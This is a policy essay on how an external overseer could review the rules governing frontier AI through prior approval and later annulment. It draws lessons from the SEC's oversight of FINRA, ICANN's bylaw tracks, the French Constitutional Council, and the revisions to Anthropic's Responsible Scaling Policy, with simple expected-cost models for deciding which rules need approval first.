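# Prior approval and later annulment: how an external overseer reviews the rules that govern AI

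## What layered review is and why AI rules might need it

In layered review, an outside overseer must approve a rule-writing body's most important rules before they take effect. The other rules take effect at once, but the overseer can strike them down later. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a United States government agency, uses roughly this system to supervise the rules of FINRA, the private body that regulates brokers. Proposals from 2026 would apply this arrangement to artificial intelligence.

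Layered review involves three parties. The developers are the companies that have to follow the rules. They are mostly frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models, though each law or proposal defines that group differently. The rule-maker writes the rules and may be a public regulator or an industry standards body. The overseer is a body outside the rule-maker that can approve the rules, send them back for revision, suspend them or annul them, whereas a body that can only comment on them is an adviser.

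Overseers do not normally draft the rules themselves, partly because judging a finished text takes less inside knowledge than writing one. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules for it. They had regulators and developers in mind, but the reasoning seems to carry over to other overseers.

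### Reviewing a rule and reviewing a model

Reviewing the rules that govern AI is different from reviewing AI models, though both can happen in advance and both come with a deadline in days. On June 2, 2026, the Trump administration issued an executive order on reviewing models. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as voluntary government review of "covered frontier models" before release. Companies may give the government access for up to 30 days. Tom's Hardware, in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, reported that an earlier draft had 90 days and that the order creates no licensing or pre-clearance requirement. It also reported that the National Security Agency and two other federal bodies will build a classified benchmark to decide which models fall under the review.

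When the government reviews a model, it examines one system from one developer before release. Reviewing a rule instead means examining a text, and the result applies to every later model. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the SEC has 60 days to reverse a minor FINRA rule change. No product is being tested during that time.

A model check still depends on the quality of the rules behind it. An evaluator who correctly applies a lax threshold can pass a dangerous model, so someone has to review the threshold. The public cannot do this under the executive order. CBS News reported in September 2026, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the White House had finalized its testing framework by early August and was keeping it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results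 or disclose who took part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to release the framework.

Auditing a developer's conduct also differs from reviewing its rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic, the AI company he runs, has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access much like an employee's. These evaluators may learn a great deal about whether a company follows its rules, but a regime has to grant power over the rules separately.

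### Four possible arrangements

Under prior approval, or ex ante review, a rule takes effect only after the overseer approves it. Under later annulment, or ex post review, the overseer can end the effect of a rule already in force. The difference matters most when the overseer does nothing, perhaps because it is short of staff or under political pressure to stay quiet. Inaction normally keeps the old rule in place under prior approval and the new one under later annulment.

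A fundamental rule is one that the regime considers important enough to require approval before it takes effect. An ordinary rule takes effect without approval, but the overseer can annul it later. The regime decides which rules belong in each category, and it can classify them badly. In these terms, the relation between rule-maker and overseer can be set up in four ways.

| Arrangement | When a new rule takes effect | Main weakness |
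|---|---|---|
| No review | When the rule-maker chooses | Nobody outside can stop or undo a bad rule |
| Prior approval of every rule | After the overseer approves it | Urgent and trivial updates wait in the same queue |
| Later annulment only | When the rule-maker chooses | A bad rule can do permanent damage before the overseer acts |
| Layered review | Fundamental rules after approval, ordinary rules at once | Someone has to sort the rules and may sort them wrongly |

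Layered review is worthwhile only if some rules can do far more damage than others and delaying the less dangerous ones causes serious problems. AI rules plausibly meet both conditions.

### Fast rules and permanent harm

AI changes faster than law does, which regulatory scholars call the pacing problem. For example, Thomas notes that a framework fitted to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. Schuett and colleagues also warn that specific rules can quickly go out of date.

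Since September 2023, Anthropic has kept a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of rules for how it handles catastrophic risk. In its dated history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short of the text in the first year. It finished one round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer in testing, but Anthropic found that existing techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. The next version extended the deadline to six months, which Anthropic justified by saying that rushing makes testing worse. The change looks sensible, but it is a small example of a rule-maker loosening a rule it had just missed, and an outsider might reasonably want to review such a change, even if only afterwards.

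The argument for reviewing rules before they take effect is that some harm is irreversible. Thomas holds that some harms from AI would be permanent and largely impossible to compensate for, so intervention has to come before dangerous capabilities reach the public. He is arguing for tests of models, but the argument also applies to rules, since a rule change can permit the release, or weaken the protection, that leads to the damage. For example, if a standards body relaxes its requirements for guarding model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and a thief copies a set of weights while the relaxed rule is in force, the overseer cannot recover them by annulling the rule.

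A rough calculation shows how speed and permanence trade off. Let *p* be the probability that a rule change is harmful, *b* the daily benefit of a good change, *h* the daily harm of a bad one, and *D* the number of days the overseer needs to reach a correct judgement. The expected costs are then:

- prior approval, which delays good changes: (1 − *p*) × *b* × *D*
- later annulment, which lets bad changes run: *p* × *h* × *D* + *p* × *r* × *L*

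Here *r* is the chance that a bad change causes a permanent loss within those *D* days, and *L* is the size of that loss. Suppose *p* = 5%, *b* = *h* = 1 and *D* = 60. If no permanent loss is possible, the expected loss is 57 with prior approval and 3 with later annulment, so the rule should take effect at once. If *r* is 1% and *L* is 1,000,000, the expected loss with later annulment rises to 503 while prior approval stays at 57, so waiting is much better.

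The numbers are invented, and real overseers make mistakes. But an update to a test protocol and a change in the conditions for releasing a model can have the same *p* and very different *L*, and a single review procedure will suit one of them badly. Delay can also be dangerous. If the change tightens a safeguard, *b* has to include the harm that the old rule allows, some of which may also be permanent.

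### Anthropic's rewrite of its own policy

The RSP began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability level, Anthropic would put stricter safeguards in place. These commitments rested on a general pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which the company restated in the change log for version 2.0 in October 2024. That pledge was a strong candidate for a fundamental rule in a developer's safety policy. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge.

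The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor at that level can make such an argument, and Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment applies in a close race against a rival that cannot make that argument. Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it did not commit to doing so.

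When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it gave three reasons for rewriting its policy: its tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might find the higher safeguards impossible to build alone. On the third point, the research institute RAND describes its top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Thomas accepts this and writes that competition left the company no choice. Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints appears in thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says the rewrite abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop.

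Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board of directors approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes its governance commitments as similar to those in the previous policy. It must publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. Anthropic announced version 3.0 on its effective date.

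The Trust is the closest to an overseer in this structure. Anthropic (2026), announcing a new trustee in July, said the trustees are independent of management and investors and hold no equity in the company. NDTV Profit, in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, reported from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the Trust can elect and remove the directors who hold a majority of the authorised board seats. The Trust therefore has power over the people who approve changes, but only a right to be consulted on the changes themselves. Trustees who objected to a new version would have to replace directors to stop it.

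Anthropic provided for stronger review elsewhere. It publishes Risk Reports, which regularly assess the danger its models pose. GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the board and the Trust must both approve a report when the case for going ahead rests partly on Anthropic adding little to the risk other developers already create. Outside experts also comment on Risk Reports, but version 3.0 requires this only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that matters for judging the risk. Anthropic said in February that its current models did not yet trigger this requirement. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures. The check does not assess the policy itself, so a developer that relaxes a rule and then follows the relaxed rule will pass.

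Version 3.2, in April, let the Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and veto the choice of reviewers. The clause on policy changes did not change and is still in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026. The RSP therefore belongs in the table's "no review" row for changes to its rules.

This is an imperfect test case because Anthropic is both the developer and the rule-maker, and the rules are voluntary, so it could have dropped the whole policy. A reasonable overseer might also have accepted the argument about careless rivals and approved the rewrite. But Anthropic would have had to make that argument before the pledge lapsed, to someone who could send the text back.

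### What a designer has to decide

Layered review requires someone to sort the rules. Anthropic calls version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and the changes in version 3.1 "minor", and few people would dispute either description. Version 2.2, from May 2025, is harder to classify. Anthropic also called it minor, and it only amended a footnote, but the amendment removed sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the scope of the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic's stricter set of protections against theft. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in the same month. A regime that sorted changes by their length, or by the author's own description, would have treated this one as ordinary.

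The overseer also needs a deadline, and the regime has to specify whether silence after it passes counts as approval or refusal. Anthropic issued five versions of the RSP between February and July 2026. An overseer that took three months to review each one would still have been reviewing version 3.0 when version 3.2 came out. Waiting for better evidence also has limits. Anthropic says that by the time its laboratory studies of biological risk produce results, more powerful models are already available.

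An overseer's power also depends on the grounds on which it may annul a rule. If it may review only whether the rule-maker followed its procedure, it would probably have found little wrong with a rewrite that Anthropic published, explained and logged. An overseer that may review whether a change raises the risk of catastrophe would have had to decide whether the argument from competition was true. This second overseer has much more power and needs a much better staff to use it.

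The choice of remedy partly determines how much the overseer may do to a rule's text. Remand sends the rule back for the rule-maker, not the overseer, to revise. Suspension stops the rule temporarily, and annulment ends it. Later annulment raises a problem that prior approval avoids, because developers will already have acted on the rule. The regime's designers have to decide whether the old rule revives, and whether a company must withdraw a model it released lawfully under the annulled one.

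Finally, the overseer needs authority, which can come from a statute, as the SEC's does, or from a treaty, a contract or the companies' consent. Consent is weakest when the overseer refuses something the companies want. If Anthropic had given an outside body a veto over changes to the RSP, it could have removed the veto in the next version, unless removing it also required that body's approval.

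## Deciding which rules need approval first

A regime can use a closed list or a test to decide which rules need approval first. A closed list, set out in the founding text, names the provisions or subjects that need approval, and every change to them goes to the overseer, however small. Under a test, someone judges how much damage each proposed change could do. A list is predictable, but its drafters have to guess years ahead which provisions will matter. Someone applying a test can catch dangers the drafters did not foresee, but may be in a hurry or have an interest in the answer. Some regimes combine the two, as the SEC does with categories of filing that partly depend on a rule's likely effect on investors.

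Two long-running regimes outside AI, one private and one constitutional, rely on lists.

### ICANN's two classes of bylaw

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, coordinates the internet's domain names. Under the *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023), ICANN's board cannot change them alone. Every amendment the board adopts also goes before the Empowered Community, an association of five groups representing regional address registries, country-code domains, generic domains such as .com, individual users and governments. The association has no staff or property and exists only to use its powers under the bylaws.

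Fundamental Bylaws are a closed list of articles and sections covering ICANN's mission, the choice of directors, the Empowered Community's powers, the procedures for challenging ICANN's decisions and a few other matters. All other provisions are Standard Bylaws. The article that contains the list is itself on the list, so the board cannot exempt a provision from approval by removing it from the list. A voluntary veto over Anthropic's policy would have lacked this safeguard.

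| | Fundamental Bylaw | Standard Bylaw |
|---|---|---|
| Board vote | Three-quarters of all directors (12 of 16) | Two-thirds of all directors (11 of 16) |
| Community vote | Three of five groups approve, at most one objects | Three of five groups reject, at most one objects to rejection |
| Time after notice | 30 days for a public forum, 21 to decide | 21 days for a petition, 7 to find a second supporter, 21 for a forum, 21 to decide |
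| If the community does nothing | The amendment is void | The amendment takes effect on the 30th day |

In both cases ICANN must publish a draft for comment before the board votes and notify the community within seven days of the vote. The timetable is longer if either forum is postponed until ICANN's next public meeting.

The board majorities required for Fundamental and Standard amendments differ by only one director, so the main difference is how silence counts. A group that misses the deadline counts as abstaining. If three of the five groups abstain, a Fundamental amendment fails and a Standard amendment survives. ICANN's *Rejection Actions vs. Approval Actions*, a set of slides for the groups involved, explains that a community that is happy with a Fundamental amendment has to actively support it, while one that is unhappy with a Standard amendment has to actively reject it.

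The Standard track is lighter but not always faster. An unopposed amendment takes effect after 30 days, but a contested one can take 70 days to get through all four stages, compared with 51 days for a Fundamental amendment.

Strictly speaking, neither of ICANN's tracks is later annulment. The community can reject a Standard amendment after the board adopts it, but the amendment doesn't take effect until the time for rejection has passed. A designer who copies the Standard track therefore gives the overseer a veto before a rule takes effect, with silence counting as consent. Urgent rules would still have to wait a month.

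### ICANN's Independent Review Process

ICANN's nearest equivalent to later annulment is its Independent Review Process, a form of binding arbitration. Anyone materially harmed by an act or omission of ICANN's board or staff can claim that it broke the bylaws or the articles of incorporation, for example by exceeding ICANN's mission. The Empowered Community can bring a claim without proving harm.

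Three panellists hear each case. The claimant and ICANN each choose one from a standing panel of at least seven, and those two choose the third. The panel examines the facts afresh, but in disputes about directors' fiduciary duties it may not replace a reasonable business judgement with its own. It should decide within six months, and the losing side then has 60 days to appeal to the full standing panel. ICANN has agreed in advance to be bound by the decision, and a claimant can ask a court to enforce it.

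A harmful rule can do a lot of damage in six months, so a claimant can ask an emergency panellist for interim relief, which may include a pause in the challenged action. The claimant must show that the harm would otherwise have no adequate remedy, that the case is at least seriously arguable, and that the balance of hardship decidedly favours the claimant.

The process is a limited check on rules. A panel can declare that the board broke the bylaws, but it has no express power to strike out a rule. It also cannot act against a Standard amendment merely because the amendment is unwise, since there is no violation to declare if the board followed the procedure and stayed within the mission.

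### How the community has used its powers

According to ICANN's *Bylaws Playbook*, a discussion draft from October 2025, the Empowered Community had never rejected a Standard amendment or voted against a Fundamental one since the process began in 2016. This may mean that the veto is too hard to use, or that the board drops proposals it expects to lose. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In 2024 ICANN consulted on a rule about when community groups could exclude matters from its accountability procedures. Few people supported it, and ICANN abandoned it.

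A narrower exclusion did pass, removing decisions on individual grants from two of ICANN's procedures for challenging decisions, including independent review. The Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2025) certified the change on January 9, 2025, 60 days after the board's vote. The deadline was originally New Year's Day, but ICANN offered an extra week, according to the Number Resource Organization (2024), which represents the regional address registries.

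On May 3, 2026, the board adopted amendments on both tracks at the same meeting. The Fundamental ones concerned the bodies and reviews that check how well ICANN runs the central registry functions behind the domain name system (CADE, *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews*, 2026). ICANN (2026) notified the community on May 11. Four of the five groups approved, all except the governments' committee. The Empowered Community Administration issued its *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) on July 3, 61 days after the board's vote.

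The Standard amendment created what the Number Resource Organization's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026) describes as a temporary pause and reset mechanism for ICANN's Specific Reviews, which are periodic examinations of matters such as ICANN's accountability and the security of the domain name system. The bylaws require most of these reviews at least every five years. The At-Large Advisory Committee, which represents individual users, petitioned on June 1 to reject the pause. It needed support from one other group within a week and got none. The Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) ended the rejection process on June 9, before any public forum. BTW Media's *The empowered community that is not a member* reports that the country-code group declined to support the petition after hearing from domain managers, and that the address group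 declined because its regional communities had sent no supporting comments.

### France's list of subjects

The French list is defined by subject. The Constitution of 1958 reserves certain matters, mostly about how the state is organised, for organic laws. These appear as "Institutional Acts" in the English text of WIPO's *Constitution of October 4*. Article 6, for example, limits presidents to two consecutive terms and leaves the details of how the article works to an organic law.

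Under Article 61, every organic law must go to the Constitutional Council before promulgation, the formal act that brings a statute into the legal order. The Council has one month to decide whether the law conforms to the Constitution, or eight days if the government says the matter is urgent, and the law cannot be promulgated until the Council rules. Ordinary laws go to the Council at this stage only if the president, the prime minister, the head of either chamber, 60 deputies or 60 senators refer them.

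Article 61-1 provides a second route, for laws already in force. Parliament added it in July 2008, in the Constitution's 24th amendment according to ICL's *France > Constitution* (2014). A party to a court case can argue that a statutory provision infringes rights and freedoms that the Constitution guarantees. The Conseil d'État or the Cour de cassation, the country's two highest courts, then decides whether to send the question to the Council.

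Article 62 sets out the consequences. If the Council finds a provision unconstitutional before promulgation, the provision never takes effect. If it does so under Article 61-1, the provision lapses when the decision is published or on a later date the Council sets. The Council also decides how far people can challenge the effects the provision has already had. The Council's decisions cannot be appealed.

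France is therefore closer to layered review than ICANN is, because an ordinary law can take effect and be struck down later. But the later review is narrower. Before promulgation, the Council can test a law against the whole Constitution, while a later challenge must concern rights and freedoms and arise in an ongoing court case. If an overseer of AI rules had similar powers, a rule that raised the risk of a catastrophe without yet infringing anyone's rights could escape the later review.

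### A test based on expected harm

For regimes that prefer a test, the rough calculation used earlier to compare speed with permanence can be turned into a sorting rule. It needs seven quantities:

- *p*, the chance that a proposed rule is bad
- *q*, the chance that review before effect catches a bad rule
- *h*, the daily harm of a bad rule in force
- *A*, the number of days until the overseer annuls it
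- *L*, the harm from a bad rule that annulment cannot undo
- *d*, the daily cost of delaying a good rule
- *T*, the number of days that approval takes

*L* is an average that already accounts for the chance of the permanent loss. A bad rule with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a loss of 5,000,000 has an *L* of 5,000.

Without prior approval, a bad rule costs *hA* while it is in force, plus *L*. Prior approval prevents this cost only when the rule is bad and the reviewers notice, so its expected benefit is *qp*(*hA* + *L*). Its expected cost is the delay to good rules, (1 − *p*)*dT*. Prior approval is better when

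*qp*(*hA* + *L*) > (1 − *p*)*dT*

Suppose *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.8, *h* = 2, *A* = 60, *d* = 1 and *T* = 90. The loss from delay is 0.9 × 1 × 90 = 81. If the rule can't cause permanent harm (*L* = 0), the benefit of prior approval is 0.08 × 120 = 9.6, and the rule should take effect at once. If *L* is 5,000, the benefit is 0.08 × 5,120 = 409.6, and the rule should wait for approval.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AI rules. They still let us find the break-even point, the value of *L* above which approval is worth the wait. With the figures above, it is about 893. The table shows the break-even point when one figure changes at a time.

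| Change | Break-even *L* |
|---|---|
| None | 893 |
| Reviewers catch only 40% of bad rules | 1,905 |
| Approval takes 30 days | 218 |
| Annulment takes a year | 283 |
| Half of all proposed rules are bad | Below zero |

Which rules should need prior approval therefore depends partly on the overseer. It should review fewer rules in advance if its reviewers miss most bad rules, because the delay then prevents little harm, and more if it takes a year to annul a rule. For the rule-maker in the last row, approval is worth the delay even when no harm is permanent, so its rules should not take effect until they are approved.

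The formula omits a good deal. Reviewers sometimes refuse good rules, and the loss can last much longer than *T* days. Review also changes what the rule-maker proposes. It may drop its worst ideas, which lowers *p*, or stop updating its rules because each update is a chore. Every rule added to the approval track also raises *T* by lengthening the queue for the others. Under the formula, annulment always comes after *A* days, but in practice someone has to notice the problem and bring a challenge. Later review also has an advantage that the formula leaves out, because a rule in force produces evidence that nobody had beforehand.

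*L* is probably the hardest term to estimate. Two careful people could disagree by a factor of a thousand about the permanent harm from a weaker security rule, and the formula would then only help them identify what they disagree about. This is a reason to use the formula when drawing up the list, while there is time to argue, and to leave as little as possible to estimate for each filing.

### Loosening and tightening a safeguard

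Under both ICANN's list and France's, a change that strengthens a protection needs the same approval as one that weakens it. Treating changes to AI rules the same way could be a serious mistake.

In the earlier example of a standards body's rule on guarding model weights, relaxing the rule risks a permanent loss, so *L* is large. If a stricter rule turns out to be bad, it wastes developers' money and perhaps some of their time, and most of that waste stops when the overseer annuls the rule. But if the stricter rule is good, every day spent waiting for approval leaves the weights under the weaker protection.

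This case adds one more term to the formula. Let *M* be the permanent harm expected under the old rule while a good new rule waits *T* days for approval. The expected loss from delay becomes (1 − *p*)(*dT* + *M*). With the same figures as before, assume that *M* = 5,000 and that the stricter rule cannot itself cause permanent harm, so *L* = 0. The benefit of prior approval is then 9.6, and the loss from delay is 0.9 × 5,090 = 4,581. The stricter rule should therefore take effect at once, but relaxing the same safeguard should wait for approval.

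A regime then needs a way to tell loosening from tightening. One workable test is whether the change would let any developer do something the old text forbade or skip something it required. By this standard, the footnote change in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy counts as loosening, and so does the earlier extension of its testing deadline. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the extension, but it would still need to submit the change for review and argue its case to the overseer.

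In practice, many changes loosen some rules and tighten others. Version 3.0, for example, dropped the general pledge to pause and introduced outside review of some risk reports. The simplest treatment is to separate the parts, let the stricter ones take effect and hold the rest for approval. If the parts cannot work separately, the whole package should wait, unless the old rule is causing urgent harm.

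There are two objections to giving stricter rules the faster track. First, stricter rules can be abused. If large developers dominate the standards body, they may favour a requirement that they already meet and that a smaller rival cannot afford. The rival may go out of business before the overseer annuls the requirement, and because that loss is permanent, *L* is not zero. Second, a stricter rule can itself be dangerous, for instance if a hurried security requirement breaks a monitoring system.

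The other objection is that rules would accumulate. If tightening is quick and loosening is slow, a mistaken emergency rule takes one day to adopt and three months to remove. An expiry date would help. A stricter rule could take effect at once and lapse after, say, 180 days unless the overseer approves it. The lapse would restore text the overseer had already accepted, so nobody would need to treat it as a new loosening.

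### When a rule is on the wrong track

ICANN's pause of its Specific Reviews shows how a rule can be put in the wrong category. The section that requires those reviews is not on the Fundamental list, so ICANN could suspend them without approval. The rules on how often ICANN must review its central registry functions are on the list. In October 2025 ICANN was preparing changes to that timetable, which needed three groups to vote in favour. Changing the timing of the registry reviews therefore got more scrutiny than pausing the Specific Reviews, which include the review of ICANN's own accountability.

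The pause was not necessarily a bad rule. ICANN's own community groups had asked for an amendment to deal with the reviews while they discussed reforming them, and four of the five had a chance to back the petition and did not. The groups might well have approved the pause if the bylaws had required their approval, but they would have had to give it explicitly. The address group, for example, received no comments from its members in support of the petition. On the Fundamental track, a similar lack of interest could have led the group to abstain, which would have counted against the amendment.

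The two kinds of sorting error are not equally harmful. With the earlier figures, sending a harmless rule (*L* = 0) for approval wastes 81 − 9.6 = 71.4, while letting a dangerous rule (*L* = 5,000) take effect without approval loses 409.6 − 81 = 328.6. If those are the only two possibilities, a doubtful rule should go for approval when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 71.4 ÷ 400, or about 18%. The exact percentage means little, but if the worst harms are permanent, a regime should not wait until a rule is more likely than not to be dangerous before requiring approval.

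A list also needs maintenance, because no one can know in advance which footnote or definition will later decide what counts as a frontier model. Listing functions alongside section numbers partly solves this. For example, the list could cover any change to the conditions for releasing a model, wherever they appear in the rulebook. This brings back some of the judgement that a list was supposed to remove, but it seems worthwhile because a list of section numbers alone gives drafters a reason to put important changes in unlisted sections.

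### Splitting and bundling

A rule-maker that wants to avoid approval can also divide a large change into small ones. Suppose a standards body requires tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. It lengthens the interval to four months, then five, then six, and each step adds 600 to the expected permanent harm. Each step counts as ordinary because it falls below the break-even point of 893, even though the full change adds 1,800 and would need approval.

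This can happen without bad faith, because honest small adjustments every few months can add up to the same result. The remedy is to compare each proposal with the last text the overseer approved, not the version currently in force. The first step in the example would still be ordinary, but the second would bring the total to 1,200, so the rule would need approval. The count restarts each time the overseer approves a text. This requires the rule-maker to keep a public, dated history of its changes, as Anthropic already does.

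A rule-maker can also do the reverse and bundle a doubtful change with several popular ones, so that the overseer has to accept or refuse them all. ICANN forbids one form of bundling. Its board may not combine an amendment that comes out of a member organisation's formal policy process with any other amendment. The community cannot reject such an amendment without that organisation's support, so adding unrelated material would confuse who has a say over what. In France the problem is smaller because Article 62 applies to individual provisions, so the Council can strike out one clause and leave the rest of the law intact.

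### Who chooses the track

If the rule-maker makes the final decision on whether a change is fundamental, it can avoid approval whenever approval looks inconvenient. An overseer with unlimited choice could be so cautious that it requires prior approval for every rule, or it could give in to political pressure and quietly let a fundamental rule through as ordinary.

Both ICANN and France provide a way to check the rule-maker's choice of category. If ICANN's board treated a Fundamental amendment as a Standard one, the Empowered Community could take the dispute to independent review, which covers claims about the community's own rights under the bylaws. In France, parliament chooses the form of a law, and the Council can check that choice when it reviews the law's constitutionality, but this review is automatic only for organic laws. If parliament put a reserved matter into an ordinary law and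 nobody referred the law to the Council in time, the mistake might be hard to correct later, because Article 61-1 covers infringements of rights, not errors of form alone.

For AI rules, a reasonable arrangement would let the rule-maker propose, with written reasons, whether a rule needs prior approval or is only subject to later annulment. The overseer could then move the rule up to prior approval within a short period. Neither should be able to move a listed rule down. If changes that loosen the rules had to wait ten days for this check, the loss from delay would be 9 using the earlier figures, compared with 81 for full approval. Changes that tighten the rules could take effect during the ten days.

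The overseer would still need enough staff to read every filing in that time. The regime should also let the overseer extend the period when many filings arrive together, because a rule-maker could otherwise submit forty changes in one afternoon and rely on the overseer to miss the one that matters.

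## How the SEC reviews FINRA's rules on two tracks

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act sets out how the SEC reviews those rules. It lets some changes take effect before anyone outside FINRA can stop them, which neither of ICANN's tracks allows.

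### FINRA and the agency above it

Broker-dealers cannot choose their rule-maker. Thomas explains that every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA can fine a member, suspend it or bar it permanently. The member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also sets requirements for FINRA's board, and at present most directors must be independent of the industry.

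FINRA is an association of brokers and dealers registered with the SEC under the U.S. Code's *Registered securities associations*. Its rules cover fairly ordinary conduct as well as fraud. For example, the legal site Free Writings describes an amendment that raised the limit on business gifts from $100 to $300 per person per year.

Congress originally left much more to the industry. The 1934 Act gave stock exchanges wide discretion to govern themselves, and the Maloney Act of 1938 extended self-regulation to trading outside the exchanges, which led to the creation of FINRA's predecessor. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank, William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Self-regulation had gaps, and in 1975 Congress put more rules under federal approval or review. According to notes to the U.S. Code, that rewrite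 was meant to consolidate and expand the SEC's oversight. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 set the current approval timetable.

### The approval track

Before FINRA files a rule change, its board or someone the board has authorised approves the text. FINRA then sends the SEC a form that sets out the change and its purpose, legal basis and likely effect on competition. According to the SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission*, FINRA also drafts the notice that the SEC publishes in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

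FINRA cannot avoid review by labeling a rule change as guidance. Under the SEC's Rule 19b-4, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a general statement to members that sets or changes a standard counts as a rule change. A statement is exempt if an existing rule "reasonably and fairly" implies it or if it is purely administrative. An AI standards body would need a similar clause, since it could otherwise weaken a testing requirement in an FAQ without review.

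The timetable comes mostly from the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, which contains Section 19.

| Step | Time allowed | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| SEC rejects a filing for defects of form | 7 business days, or 21 days if it is unusually long and complex or raises new issues | Receipt |
| FINRA posts the change on its website | 2 business days | Filing |
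| SEC sends the notice to the Federal Register | 15 days | Website posting |
| Public comments | Usually 21 days | Publication |
| SEC approves, disapproves or opens proceedings | 45 days, or 90 with an extension | Publication |
| SEC decides after proceedings | 180 days, or 240 with an extension | Publication |

The SEC can extend either decision period if it publishes its reasons or if FINRA agrees. The 240 days include the first stage, so a review can last at most about eight months from publication. The SEC must normally wait at least 30 days after publication before approving a proposed rule, though it can act sooner if it publishes a good reason. If it opens proceedings, it must tell FINRA which grounds for disapproval it is considering and offer a hearing.

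The SEC must approve a rule change if it finds the change consistent with the Act and the SEC's own rules, and must disapprove the change if it cannot make that finding. Either way, the SEC publishes an order explaining its reasons.

But the change counts as approved if the SEC fails to act in time in the first stage, or if it opens proceedings and does not finish them by the deadline. The SEC also cannot push back the deadline by delaying the notice. If it does not send the notice to the Federal Register within 15 days of FINRA's website posting, the posting date becomes the publication date.

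Default approval protects FINRA from an overseer that never decides, but it also lets a rule pass without anyone at the SEC finding that it meets the legal standard. ICANN's Fundamental amendments instead fail if the community does nothing. For an AI rule that relaxes a safeguard, ICANN's default looks safer, because under default approval an understaffed overseer would let the most dangerous filings through along with the harmless ones. The SEC's deadlines would still be worth copying, since a regime can set a 90-day limit and treat silence as refusal.

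The SEC must consult a more knowledgeable agency on some subjects. Before it approves a FINRA rule that mainly concerns government securities, it must consider the Treasury's views and answer any written comments. If the Treasury concludes that the rule would harm the market's liquidity or burden competition unnecessarily, the SEC can still approve the rule, but only after finding it necessary and appropriate despite that conclusion. An overseer of AI rules could likewise consult a technical agency without giving it a veto.

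### The immediate track

FINRA itself designates which of its rule changes take effect immediately. The Act allows this for fees, internal administration and interpretations of existing rules, and lets the SEC add other categories. Rule 19b-4 contains the full list.

| Type of change | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Policy, practice or interpretation under an existing rule | Must concern that rule's meaning, administration or enforcement |
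| Fee or other charge | No test of its effect on investors |
| Administration of the organization | Must concern administration alone |
| Existing service of a clearing agency, which settles trades | Generally no harm to the assets it holds and no significant effect on users' rights |
| Existing trading system | No significant effect on investors or competition, and no limit on access |
| Other non-controversial change | No significant effect on investors or competition, advance notice and a 30-day delay |

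A change to FINRA's gift limit does not fit any of the first five rows, so it would need approval unless FINRA could plausibly call it non-controversial.

A non-controversial rule change takes effect on filing but does not become operative, meaning members cannot use it, for 30 days unless the SEC shortens the wait. The rule-maker must also send the SEC the text at least five business days before filing, a requirement that still applied in 2026. The SEC therefore has about five weeks to spot a mistake before anyone acts on the rule. A similar delay would be an easy precaution for AI rules, since suspending a rule during the delay prevents both temporary and permanent harm.

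The interpretation category is riskier because it has no delay and the rule-maker doesn't have to show that the effect on investors is small. This would matter for AI. Anthropic's 2025 footnote, for example, took certain insiders out of the scope of its security standard. A standards body could describe a change like that as a clarification of whom the standard covers and put it into force the same day. A regime that adopts this category should probably exclude any interpretation that loosens a rule.

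### Sixty days to suspend

After a change takes immediate effect, the SEC has 60 days from the filing date to suspend it. The suspension is only temporary, and the SEC must then open the same proceedings as on the approval track, although Thomas describes this as a power to reverse the change. The threshold for suspending is low, because suspension need only appear necessary or appropriate in the public interest, to protect investors or otherwise to further the purposes of the Act.

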